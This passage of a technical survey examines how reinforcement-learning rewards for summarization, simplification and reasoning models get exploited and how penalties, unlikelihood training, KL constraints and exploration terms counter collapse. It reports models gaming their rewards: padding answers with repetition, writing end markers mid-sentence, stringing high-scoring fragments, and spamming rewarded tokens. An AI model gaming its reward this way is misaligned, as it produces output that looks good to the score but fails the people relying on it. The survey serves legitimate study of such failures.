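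| Samples that break a rule | Average reward | Push on each clean sample | Push on each rule-breaking sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.35 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.05 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If the model breaks a rule in 95 percent of its samples, a group of eight has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one clean sample. At 99 percent, that chance falls to about 8 percent. Larger groups keep the penalty working for longer, but once every sample in a group breaks a rule, the model again can't learn from comparing them.

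Laban and colleagues trained six models with ordinary self-critical training, and another six for each setting of four, six and eight samples per paragraph. More samples led to a higher average reward and less variation between runs. They attribute this to a better estimate of the typical reward and to not having to generate a separate greedy output. Part of the gain may simply come from training on more samples. They stopped at eight because graphics-card memory was limited.

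### Repetition penalties for reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models have added similar penalties, often because they also reward length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. When they rewarded only correct answers, many responses grew too long for the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. They then made the reward depend on length as well. Correct responses earned more if they were shorter, while wrong ones lost less if they were longer, so that the model would keep working on difficult problems.

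This gave the model a way to reduce its losses without solving anything. After enough training, it lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also seemed to try fewer approaches, since the word "alternatively," appeared less often. Yeo and colleagues countered the repetition by penalizing repeated word sequences. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response.

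The Summary Loop applies its penalty to the whole summary. If the last six words of a 40-word summary repeat an earlier phrase, the update makes all 40 words less likely, including 34 that may be good. Over many samples, the good words' probabilities should recover, because those words also appear in summaries that pass. A penalty on only the repeated tokens doesn't depend on this averaging. This difference matters more when a response has thousands of tokens.

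Other systems deduct an amount that grows with the repetition. *HAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason more briefly, counts the tokens that belong to repeated three-token sequences and divides by the length of the response. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect manipulated images and text, uses

$$R_{\text{rep}} = -\left(1 - \frac{\text{number of different three-token sequences}}{\text{total number of three-token sequences}}\right)$$

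The next table applies the formulas to two texts, treating each word as one token and ignoring punctuation. The first is "The council closed the bridge, the council closed the bridge". The second has 100 words and uses one three-word phrase twice, in separate places, with no other repetition.

| Penalty | Ten words, one clause written twice | 100 words, one phrase used twice |
|---|---|---|
| Summary Loop | −2 | −2 |
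| *HAPO* | −1 | −0.06 |
| *OmniVL-Guard* | −0.375 | −0.01 |

The rewards are on different scales, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but the proportional penalties are much smaller for an accidental repeat than for a loop. When two outputs both contain repetition, these penalties cancel out only if the amounts are the same. A model that repeats itself in every response can therefore still improve by repeating itself less. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model whose length rewards had also led to padding, combines the two approaches. Its penalty is based on the share of repeated three-word sequences but applies only above a threshold.

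A proportional penalty can still be too strong. In *HAPO*, a penalty with a weight of 1, equal to the reward for a correct answer, shortened responses but lowered accuracy by about 5, 8 and 9 percent on three mathematics tests, with the largest loss on the hardest test. The paper suggests a lower weight or a rule based on longer sequences. Mathematical working often needs to restate an expression from one line to the next, so a rule based on three tokens probably penalises useful steps as well as padding.

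Rewarding length doesn't always lead to lasting repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics without answers, rewarding only the format and length of its responses. At first, the longest repeated passage took up a large share of each response, mainly because the model wrote the command that marks a final answer several times in a row. The same happened in a model trained on correct answers. In both models, the repetition largely disappeared within 15 training steps and did not return.

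### Unlikelihood training

A developer who has human-written examples can discourage repetition without sampling any output. In *unlikelihood training*, which Welleck and colleagues introduced, the model learns to predict each next word of a human text and also to give less probability to words that have already appeared. Nair and Singh (2021), in *On Reducing Repetition in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to news summaries. The loss for word $i$ is

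$$L_i = -\log p(y_i) - \sum_{c \in C_i} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct next word, $C_i$ is the set of earlier words in the summary apart from $y_i$, and every probability depends on the article and the words so far.

A reference summary might begin "The council closed the bridge after". If the model gives "bridge" a probability of 0.9 when it should predict "after", the second term adds 2.3 to the loss. If that probability is 0.01, the term adds only 0.01. The term does not penalize a word at a position where the human writer repeated it, so the model can still learn when to repeat "the".

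This loss penalizes specific words at specific points, while the Summary Loop's penalty is one number for the whole summary. It also works when the model always repeats itself, because the update doesn't depend on comparing two outputs. However, its first term needs a human-written summary, and self-scored training is meant to work without one. The second term needs only the earlier words, so in principle a developer could apply it to generated text.

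In Nair and Singh's test, the extra loss cut the share of four-token sequences that repeated an earlier one from 24 to 9 percent and raised ROUGE-1 from 21.3 to 25.4. Both models' ROUGE-1 scores were still far below those of the summarizers that Paulus and colleagues trained in 2017. For an article about a man given a two-year suspended sentence, the ordinary model wrote "the middle of the middle of" over and over. The model with the extra loss avoided the loop but gave the sentence as three months.

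### Blocking repetition while the model writes

A program can also prevent repetition after training by changing how it picks tokens. The strictest method, which Paulus and colleagues used when they tested their summarizers, gives zero probability to any token that would complete a three-word sequence already in the text, so no such sequence can recur. But the model itself stays the same, so it may still produce the next most likely wording of the same idea, and the program has to apply the block every time anyone uses the model.

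Milder methods lower the probability of earlier tokens without ruling them out. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) tested several of them with 24 prompts for structured text, drawing 15 responses to each with a limit of 3,000 tokens. When the penalty had a fixed maximum, some responses still looped until they reached the token limit. Such a penalty stops growing after the first few copies of a phrase, while Xu and colleagues found that each early copy makes the next one more probable. If continuing the loop becomes so probable that the maximum penalty can't offset it, the loop can go on indefinitely.

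A frequency penalty grows with each use of a token, so it eventually breaks a loop. With Qwen3-8B, however, loops could still take hold as late as the 86th repetition before the penalty broke them. A penalty that grows without limit also affects words that a long text needs to reuse, such as "the" or the name of its subject.

Another option is to stop generating when the model appears to be stuck in a loop. *Nougat* (2023), a system that transcribes scanned academic papers, sometimes repeated one sentence until it reached its limit of 4,096 tokens. It could also alternate between two sentences and change a few words, so checking for exact copies was not enough. Instead, the program monitored a signal based on the score of the model's top choice at each position, and treated a persistently low value over the last 200 tokens as a sign of a loop. Stopping saves computing time but leaves the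 rest of the page untranscribed. The developers also replaced randomly chosen tokens with wrong ones during training to make loops less likely.

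## How well did guard rails work in summarization and simplification?

After training, few of the Summary Loop's summaries broke its three rules. Laban and colleagues found a repeated three-word sequence in 2 percent of them, a missing end marker in 5 percent and frame-filling in 2.5 percent. They call the rules "simple and effective", but they don't report the same figures for a summarizer trained without them, so it isn't clear how much the low rates are due to the rules.

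### ROUGE results

On the CNN and Daily Mail test articles, the Summary Loop beat earlier systems trained without human summaries and came close to some trained on them.

| Method | Learned from human summaries | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | No | 40.3 | 17.7 | 36.6 |
| TextRank, which picks out sentences | No | 35.2 | 12.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 without further training | No | 29.3 | 8.3 | 26.6 |
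| Summary Loop | No | 37.7 | 14.8 | 34.7 |
| Pointer-Generator | Yes | 36.4 | 15.7 | 33.4 |
| Improved Pointer-Generator | Yes | 39.5 | 17.3 | 36.4 |
| Bottom-Up | Yes | 41.2 | 18.7 | 38.3 |
| PEGASUS (large version) | Yes | 44.1 | 21.3 | 40.9 |

On the Newsroom articles, the 24-word version had a ROUGE-1 of 27.0, compared with 24.5 for TextRank and 27.5 for the improved Pointer-Generator. The first three sentences of each article again scored higher, at 32.0.

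The trained summarizer was also a good starting point for learning from human examples. After further training on a tenth of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 38.7, slightly more than the 38.4 that GPT-2 reached after training on all of them.

These results are weak evidence of whether the guard rails worked, because a summary can score well on ROUGE and still have the faults the rules are meant to prevent, as the broken motor-racing summary did.

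### High scores, but more errors

The Summary Loop's summaries also scored higher than human-written ones on its own measures of coverage (0.404 against 0.392 on average) and fluency (0.627 against 0.612), even though they were shorter (47 words against about 59). If these two scores captured everything that matters, the Summary Loop's summaries would be better than the human-written ones.

A manual check suggests that they were not. The first author labelled errors in 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system wrote each one.

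| | Improved Pointer-Generator | Bottom-Up | Summary Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the article | 11% | 31% | 24% |
| Contains an ungrammatical sentence | 7% | 15% | 18% |
| Fluency score | 0.508 | 0.538 | 0.627 |
| Average length of copied passages, in words | 25.2 | 14.8 | 7.8 |

The higher a system's fluency score, the more ungrammatical summaries it produced. With only three systems this could be a coincidence, but it shows that the score can rank systems in the wrong order for grammar.

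Copying probably explains part of the difference. The Pointer-Generator copied long passages from the article, which leaves less room for mistakes, and 39 percent of its summaries involved no rewriting. The Summary Loop cut, merged and reworded sentences far more often. It used these techniques 425 times, and 59 percent of those uses were in summaries without errors, compared with 50 percent for Bottom-Up and 72 percent for the Pointer-Generator.

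With 200 summaries per system, chance could explain the differences between the Summary Loop and Bottom-Up, but it is unlikely to explain the larger differences between the Summary Loop and the Pointer-Generator. One person assigned all the labels, and that person had helped build one of the systems and might have recognised its style.

Bad grammar appeared in 18 percent of summaries, but only 5 percent lacked an end marker, so most of the ungrammatical summaries must have passed the rule against unfinished sentences. Laban and colleagues later used the model-sharing site Hugging Face to publish sample summaries of a short article about boulder tracks on Mars. The top-ranked summary from the 46-word model uses "spotted elsewhere on" three times in four sentences, which breaks the repetition rule. The samples from the 24-word model include a loop about "tracks discovered by scientists exploring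 the tracks", and three of the four stop mid-sentence. The sample code cuts each output at its end marker, so the model seems to have learned to write the marker without finishing the sentence. There are too few samples to estimate an error rate, and the code searches for highly probable text, which tends to encourage repetition.

### What a test of the rules would need

The best evidence for the frame-filling rule is an informal before-and-after comparison. Before the rule, one model had come to use the "talks with" frame for every summary. After it, few of the final models' summaries broke the rule. But other settings may also have changed between those runs.

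To measure the effect properly, a researcher would train the same summarizer on the same articles with all three rules, with none, and with each rule removed in turn. Results from reinforcement learning vary from run to run, so each of these five versions would need several runs. The 10-word summarizer took ten days to train on one graphics card. Three runs of each version would take about 150 days on one card, or about ten days on fifteen cards.

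Besides counting violations, the test would need measures that no rule uses, because a penalty can suppress the pattern it targets while the model repeats itself in some other way. These could include blind ratings of accuracy and grammar by several readers, and a count of word sequences that many summaries share, wherever they occur. The test would have to track these measures throughout training, since a rule might only delay a fault. Other researchers could run such a test, because Laban and colleagues have released their training script, the guard-rail program and 11,490 test summaries.

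### *Keep it Simple* on automatic measures

For *Keep it Simple*, Laban and colleagues tested their model on 500 paragraphs from the Newsela pairs. They used two scores that require a human simplification for comparison. SARI rates which words a system added, kept and deleted, and BLEU measures overlap with the human version. They also counted how often the output had a lower reading level than the original, using two readability measures, Flesch-Kincaid and Lexile. The training reward included Flesch-Kincaid but not Lexile, because Lexile's code isn't public.

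| Simplification | SARI | BLEU | Lower Flesch-Kincaid level | Lower Lexile level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (Newsela) | – | – | 87% | 79% |
| *Keep it Simple* | 0.709 | 0.526 | 100% | 72% |
| ACCESS, trained on Wikipedia pairs | 0.674 | 0.644 | 93% | 64% |
| Unsup NTS, trained without pairs | 0.677 | 0.535 | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-2 trained on Newsela pairs | 0.470 | 0.719 | 68% | 52% |

*Keep it Simple* beat the human writers on the readability formula used in its reward but did worse than them on Lexile level, which was not in the reward. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but ACCESS shows it too, and it did not use the formula as a reward. Part of the gap is probably because Lexile level is harder to lower, as Laban and colleagues also observe. Some of the improvement carried over to Lexile, where *Keep it Simple* had the best result of any system.

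It also lost more of the content. Its paragraphs were 15 percent shorter than the originals and had a coverage of 0.64, while the human versions were 8 percent shorter and had a coverage of 0.75.

### Did the simpler text help readers?

Laban and colleagues then tested whether people could use the simplified text more quickly. Paid participants read news passages of about 200 words and answered five multiple-choice questions on each, resubmitting until every answer was correct. Each passage came in one of five versions. The analysis covers 244 submissions, excluding those with ten or more retries.

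| Version | Average time (seconds) | Attempts | Length relative to original | Speed-up adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174.0 | 4.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human simplification | 163.3 | 5.10 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| *Keep it Simple* | 142.6 | 4.10 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-2 trained on Newsela pairs | 161.0 | 4.70 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| ACCESS | 188.5 | 6.69 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Readers of the *Keep it Simple* versions needed 18 percent less time than readers of the originals, a statistically significant difference. Some of that may come from shorter text. The adjusted figure assumes that time is proportional to length, so a text with 87 percent of the words should take

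$$0.87 \times 174.0 \approx 151 \text{ seconds}$$

and 151 divided by 142.6 is 1.06. On this measure the human simplifications did best. But the adjustment is probably too strong, because the correlation between length and time was only 0.09. Without it, the speed-up is 1.22, and the true effect of simpler wording probably lies somewhere in between.

Most of the gain came from one of the four passages, the one about an iceberg, where the average time fell from 208 to 119 seconds. For the other three, it fell only from about 161 to 150 seconds, or 7 percent. Each version of a passage had just 10 to 14 readers, so a few slow readers could change its average considerably.

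Faster answers don't guarantee an accurate text either. In one original text, 54 library camps "were held virtually". The *Keep it Simple* version changed this to 54 "were held mostly", which is meaningless but passes both guard rails.

### Removing one part of the reward

Laban and colleagues trained three further models, each without one of the main scores.

| Score removed | SARI | BLEU | Lower Flesch-Kincaid level | Lower Lexile level | Coverage |
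|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.526 | 100% | 72% | 0.636 |
| Fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 99% | 95% | 0.901 |
| Salience | 0.695 | 0.591 | 100% | 65% | 0.701 |
| Simplicity | 0.672 | 0.617 | 51% | 23% | 0.809 |

The model trained without the fluency score improved on every measure except Flesch-Kincaid, but it had learned to string high-scoring phrases together and wrote text such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated." Laban and colleagues see this as a sign of the limits of SARI and BLEU. A test of guard rails that relied on such measures could favour the worse model.

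The fragments would probably have passed both guard rails, because the outputs were about as long as the originals and a sentence can be chopped up without adding new names. In this system, the fluency score keeps the model writing full sentences.

Removing the salience score raised coverage, even though the score rewards coverage. Without it, the outputs were about as long as the originals, which probably explains the increase.

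Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a run without the guard rails, or reports how often the final model broke them. The project involved around 200 training experiments of about a week each, so two more runs would have added little to the total training time.

### Why the second system used different rules

Like the Summary Loop, *Keep it Simple* penalises faults that its developers had seen, but it uses none of the Summary Loop's three rules. The paper doesn't explain the change. The task may have made frame-filling less rewarding. A sentence with three slots can restore several of a summary's 15 keywords, but few of the missing words when the program hides 40 percent of a paragraph. "The mayor talks with engineers about the bridge" would also be too short for any original longer than 13 words.

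The ban on new names addresses a problem that the earlier rules did not cover, though Laban and colleagues call the ban "rudimentary" and say that their models still produce false statements. A sample on Hugging Face contains simplified versions of a report about a Japanese capsule carrying asteroid soil. In one output, the mission "was designed to test the performance of the country's space fleet". The original does not say this, but the rule allows the sentence because it adds no new name.

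### Rules in other summarizers

Penalties of this kind predate the Summary Loop. *A novel repetition normalized adversarial reward for headline generation* (2019) added a repetition penalty to the reward and reported a large drop in repeated phrases. *Q-learning with Language Model for Edit-based Unsupervised Summarization* (2020) trained a model that edits a sentence step by step. An edit that broke a limit on compression or on reconstructing the original got a reward of −1, and training ignored the steps after it.

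Limiting what a model can write can also prevent some faults. Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim (2022), in *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that only chooses which words of a sentence to keep, so it can't add a formulaic frame or repeat itself in a loop. But when training used few samples per sentence, the model tended to use another easy strategy, keeping just the first words. They countered this by drawing 100 samples and training only on the best one.

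They also tested a rule against unnecessary words such as "Thursday", which their model sometimes kept. They trained the model further with an extra reward of 1 for outputs without such words and 0 for outputs with them. The share of day words that it kept fell from 12 to 1 percent, and it also learned to delete the "on" in "on Monday". They didn't run the same extra training without the rule for comparison, but a drop this large is hard to explain otherwise. However, banning a short list of words is easier than stopping frame-filling, because a program can recognise every violation and the model only has to delete the word.

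In *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization*, Hyun, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied their rules after training. Their program generates 20 candidate summaries, discards any that name a day of the week or end in a word such as "to" or "the", and picks the remaining one with the highest reward. They tested removing several parts of the reward, but did not test removing this filter.

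In another of their experiments, ROUGE-1 was 29.63 with a single candidate, which left the filter nothing to choose from, and 29.94 with 20 candidates. This suggests that the filter probably added little to ROUGE, although the single-candidate summaries were also a word longer on average, which tends to raise the score. ROUGE scores might not reflect a bad ending anyway.

Hyun and colleagues found further evidence against automatic fluency scores. Their system scored lower on fluency than a competing system, 0.886 to 0.914. But when three native speakers compared 100 pairs of summaries, the majority found the summary from Hyun and colleagues' system more fluent in 32 pairs and the competitor's in 10, with the rest tied.

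### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly penalise length, copying or lost meaning, and many of their penalties are graded. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a summarizer that shortens job descriptions for a search engine. Its length penalty is

$$P = -w r^2$$

where $r$ is the length of the summary divided by that of the original. With the chosen weight of 0.4, an uncut description loses 0.4 points and one cut to 7 percent of its length loses only 0.002. The penalty thus pushes hard against long text and hardly at all against text that is already short. The system cut typical descriptions by 93 percent while staying within a 2 percent limit on lost ranking quality. The model still wrote well-formed text, and switched to terse notes only when the weight was high.

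Whether a rule is needed can depend on the main score. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarize what a service knows about a user. Training needed a format penalty when the reward came from predicting single actions, but not when it came from ranking a list of items. Rewards based on log-probabilities were especially easy to exploit and led to summaries that concentrated on the user's activities and left out most other information.

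For Catalan, *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) used SARI as the reward, so its training needed human simplifications. It guards against two faults with

$$R = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\text{SARI}}{100} - P_{\text{copy}}\right) \times P_{\text{len}}$$

$P_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.5 if the model copies the original when the human writer changed it, and 0 otherwise, so such a copy gets no reward if its SARI is 50 or less. $P_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for outputs of acceptable length and shrinks exponentially for longer ones. The developers added it because extra text gave the model more chances to match words in the human version, just as extra words can raise a ROUGE score.

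*RLDE* (2026), a system that edits documents to make them more readable, subtracts points when an edit changes the meaning or shortens the text beyond a set threshold. It also subtracts 0.05 points for an edit that changes nothing. Its developers also checked the results against criteria outside the reward.

### Tests that remove a penalty

A few recent papers report the kind of comparison that the Summary Loop lacks, though usually for graded scores. *Right at My Level* (2026) trained a simplifier to use vocabulary suited to the reader's level, with separate rewards for preserving meaning and for coherence. Without the meaning reward, the model used more of the target vocabulary, but its score for preserving meaning fell by 27.9 points. Without the coherence reward, the model again did well on vocabulary, but its coherence score fell to 54.6, which the scoring instructions describe as "frequently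 unnatural".

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trained a model to summarize another model's unfinished reasoning. The reward was higher when the second model continued from the summary much as it would have from the full text. Since the reward also penalized length, the researchers used a separate comparison to test whether shorter summaries alone could explain the gain. They also compared how often summaries hit the length limit before and after training. The Summary Loop paper doesn't make this comparison for its own rule.

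The clearest test of removing a guard rail comes from outside summarization. *ATLAS* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, rewarding it for using special "functional" tokens in its reasoning and penalizing it for using too many. Without that penalty, the model wrote up to 18.7 of these tokens per response to collect the reward, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 47.0 percent. Removing the length penalty made responses 43.8 percent longer but no more accurate. In *HAPO*, however, a run with a repetition penalty was less accurate than the one without it, so testing the Summary Loop without each of its rules could show that the rule helps or that it hurts.

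## Can a general constraint stop the drift?

Each guard rail so far targets a fault that developers had already seen. A constraint that targets no particular fault could, in principle, also limit faults that nobody has anticipated. The most common one is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before training. Another kind, called *exploration*, rewards the model for keeping its answers varied.

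### What the KL penalty does

With the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

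$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to 1. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

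Without the KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, which the policy maximises by giving all the probability to the output with the highest reward. Unless several outputs tie for the highest reward, any variety lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make this argument in *RL with KL Penalties is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*. They treat the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so the penalised optimum keeps some probability on everything the reference model might have written.

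How much it keeps depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model uses the "talks with" frame in 1 percent of its summaries of an article. Summaries with that frame score 1.15, and all others score 0.85.

| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the frame's odds | Frame's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 80% |
| 0.03 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

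The formula applies equally to good summaries. If the summary that scored 1.15 were excellent, a $\beta$ of 0.3 would still keep it below 3 percent. A guard rail is more selective, because it changes only the faulty output's reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, subtracting 2 points from the frame's reward multiplies its odds by $e^{-20}$, or about two billionths.

### When closeness doesn't protect quality

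In 2022 Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score their models reached at a given distance from the starting model. It mainly made training settle sooner, so it affected quality much as stopping early would.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identified a case in which the penalty can fail completely, depending on how rare very large scoring errors are. Suppose a policy draws a small share $\epsilon$ of its outputs from those with a reward above some high value $t$, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the reference model writes such outputs with probability $p_t$, the average reward rises by at least about $\epsilon t$, while the KL divergence is at most $\epsilon \log(1/p_t)$. The table uses $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, so the average reward rises by about 1,000 in both rows.

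| How the probability of a reward above $t$ falls | $p_t$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly, as $1/t^2$ (a heavy tail) | $10^{-12}$ | at most 0.03 |
| Quickly, as $e^{-t}$ (a light tail) | $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ | about 1,000 |

With the heavy tail, the model gains an enormous reward for almost no penalty, and 99.9 percent of its outputs stay the same. If the high rewards come from scoring errors, quality hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues measured several reward models and found tails that looked light, so the result is more a warning about future rewards than an account of known failures.

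Heavy tails also can't explain the collapses in earlier sections. Coverage scores and majority-vote rewards can't exceed 1, so neither has a heavy tail. A bigger problem with majority voting is that the starting point of the comparison can move.

### How majority voting sharpens a model

He and colleagues apply the formula for $\pi^*$ to majority voting, where the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. If the majority answer has a probability of $p$ under the reference model, its probability at the optimum is

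$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.72, and a majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64. What happens next depends on the reference model.

| Round | Reference reset to the current model | Reference and reward fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
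| 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

With a fixed reference, 0.64 is already the best trade-off, so further training changes nothing. But if each round uses the current model as its reference, the odds grow by the same factor every round.

He et al. prove that in the second situation, where each round starts from the current model, the majority answer's probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout, which is likely if the model draws many samples, and that each update covers at least a minimum fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. If every round reaches its optimum, the remaining gap to 1 eventually shrinks to $e^{-1/\beta}$ of its previous size each round, or 37 percent at $\beta = 1$.

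In the limit, outputs that lead to the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities. The model can therefore still word its reasoning in varied ways, even though it settles on a single answer.

The theorem was tested by training a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem made up 7 to 15 percent of the samples at the start and 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50 steps. The most common answer stayed the same on all four problems.

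The theorem predicts that, for each question, training will lead the model to the answer that was most common at the start. Training therefore helps on questions where that answer is right and entrenches the error where it is wrong. Another experiment, which used a confidence reward, is consistent with this. Of 25 problems trained separately, the model's most likely answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three. On the other 22, training increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

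Shafayat and colleagues observed a model giving the same answer to all questions, which the theorem doesn't predict. For that to happen, an update on one question must affect the others, and the theorem treats each question separately. He and colleagues saw such an effect in one test, where training on any one of six problems for which the model mostly favoured a wrong answer changed its answers to two unrelated problems from wrong to right. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, training could also spread a bad habit from one question to others.

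### How strong a fixed reference would have to be

The right-hand column of the table suggests keeping the reference fixed and the penalty strong. If the majority answer starts at a probability of 0.40, keeping it below 0.90 requires $\beta$ to be above 0.38. He and colleagues tested 0.005, and Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001. At 0.005, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so even with a fixed reference the optimum gives it practically all the probability. The comparison is rough because training software often rescales the rewards, but the penalties in these experiments were probably far too weak to change the result of training.

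In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, the KL divergence jumped just as accuracy fell, despite the penalty. In tests by He and colleagues, a penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic. They tested three other settings with majority voting.

| Setting | Range tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used per update, out of batches of 64 questions | 1 to 64 questions' worth | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
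| Samples per question | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; stable for a full pass through the data at 8 or fewer |
| Sampling temperature (randomness) | 0.6 to 1.2 | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8; stable for longer at 1.2, with lower peak accuracy |

Small updates did harm because the model kept learning from answers and votes that an earlier version of itself had produced. According to He and colleagues, taking more samples per question speeds up the sharpening because a larger vote strengthens the signal in favour of the majority answer. This is less intuitive, since a larger vote should also be more reliable.

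Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. He and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental limit. That seems right for the reward itself, but their experiments don't rule out that a much stronger KL penalty could prevent the collapse. However, a strong penalty would also hold back useful learning. At $\beta = 1$, a model that starts with a probability of 0.40 on a correct majority answer could only reach 0.64. *RAGEN-2* also reports that KL and entropy terms can contribute to template collapse when the reward barely varies.

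Using fewer problems worked better than adding the penalty. Over 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. It did not collapse even with 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answers to them were almost all wrong. Accuracy on separate tests still improved. The KL divergence reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, so stable and collapsing runs can be quite close on this measure. A developer capping the KL divergence would have little room between a cap that stops learning and one that permits collapse.

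### Why some models last longer

The same reward can quickly ruin one model but help another for hundreds of steps. He and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with majority-vote rewards, using settings chosen to bring on collapse early. The models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers, so they propose using the collapse step to test how trainable a model is. The test used about a fifth as many tokens as full training. Although they describe it as needing no labels, a developer needs true answers to measure collapse, which they define as the point where fewer than 1 percent of the majority-vote rewards match the true ones.

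Size offered no protection. In the Qwen3 family, a model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed stable for longer than one with 4 billion.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) compared models across subjects, using 1,024 training problems. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in models with extra mathematical training. A general Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, and other models didn't improve at all. Self-certainty, one of the two gentler rewards in He and colleagues' comparison, led to collapse in every setting tested.

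Varied output did not predict success. When the paper trained models on eight mathematics problems with true answers, Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on new problems. Whether a solution's steps supported its final answer, as judged by another language model, was a better predictor. Llama reached many of its correct answers through working that didn't justify them.

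The paper then prepared a small Llama model differently before reinforcement learning, by continuing its original training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning it on worked solutions. This model improved with majority voting, while the standard version had not. Worked solutions mattered most, since fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. This preparation changes the model beforehand rather than constraining the training step, and it relies on a large supply of good examples, which self-scored training was supposed to make unnecessary.

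### How much exploration prevents collapse?

Variety may not be enough for good reasoning, but once a model has stopped writing the correct answer, voting or selection cannot recover it. Developers therefore add exploration terms, usually choosing their strength by trial and error. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong such a term has to be.

They start with a single question that has $n$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength $c$ pulls all the answers towards equal probability. There are three regimes:

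- If $c$ is below $1/n$, only policies that favour one answer are stable.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, only the even spread is stable.
- In between, both are stable and the starting point decides.

With ten answers the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. When one answer leads and the others are equal, the leader's share $M$ stays constant if

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

At $c = 0.2$ this has two solutions, 0.24 and 0.76. The lower one is a tipping point. A leading answer that starts above 24 percent grows to 76 percent, while one that starts below it falls back to 10 percent, level with the rest. Exploration, like the guard rails, works best before a habit forms. From a nearly even start, $c = 0.10$ is enough, but $c$ must exceed 0.27 to stop a leader that already has 40 percent.

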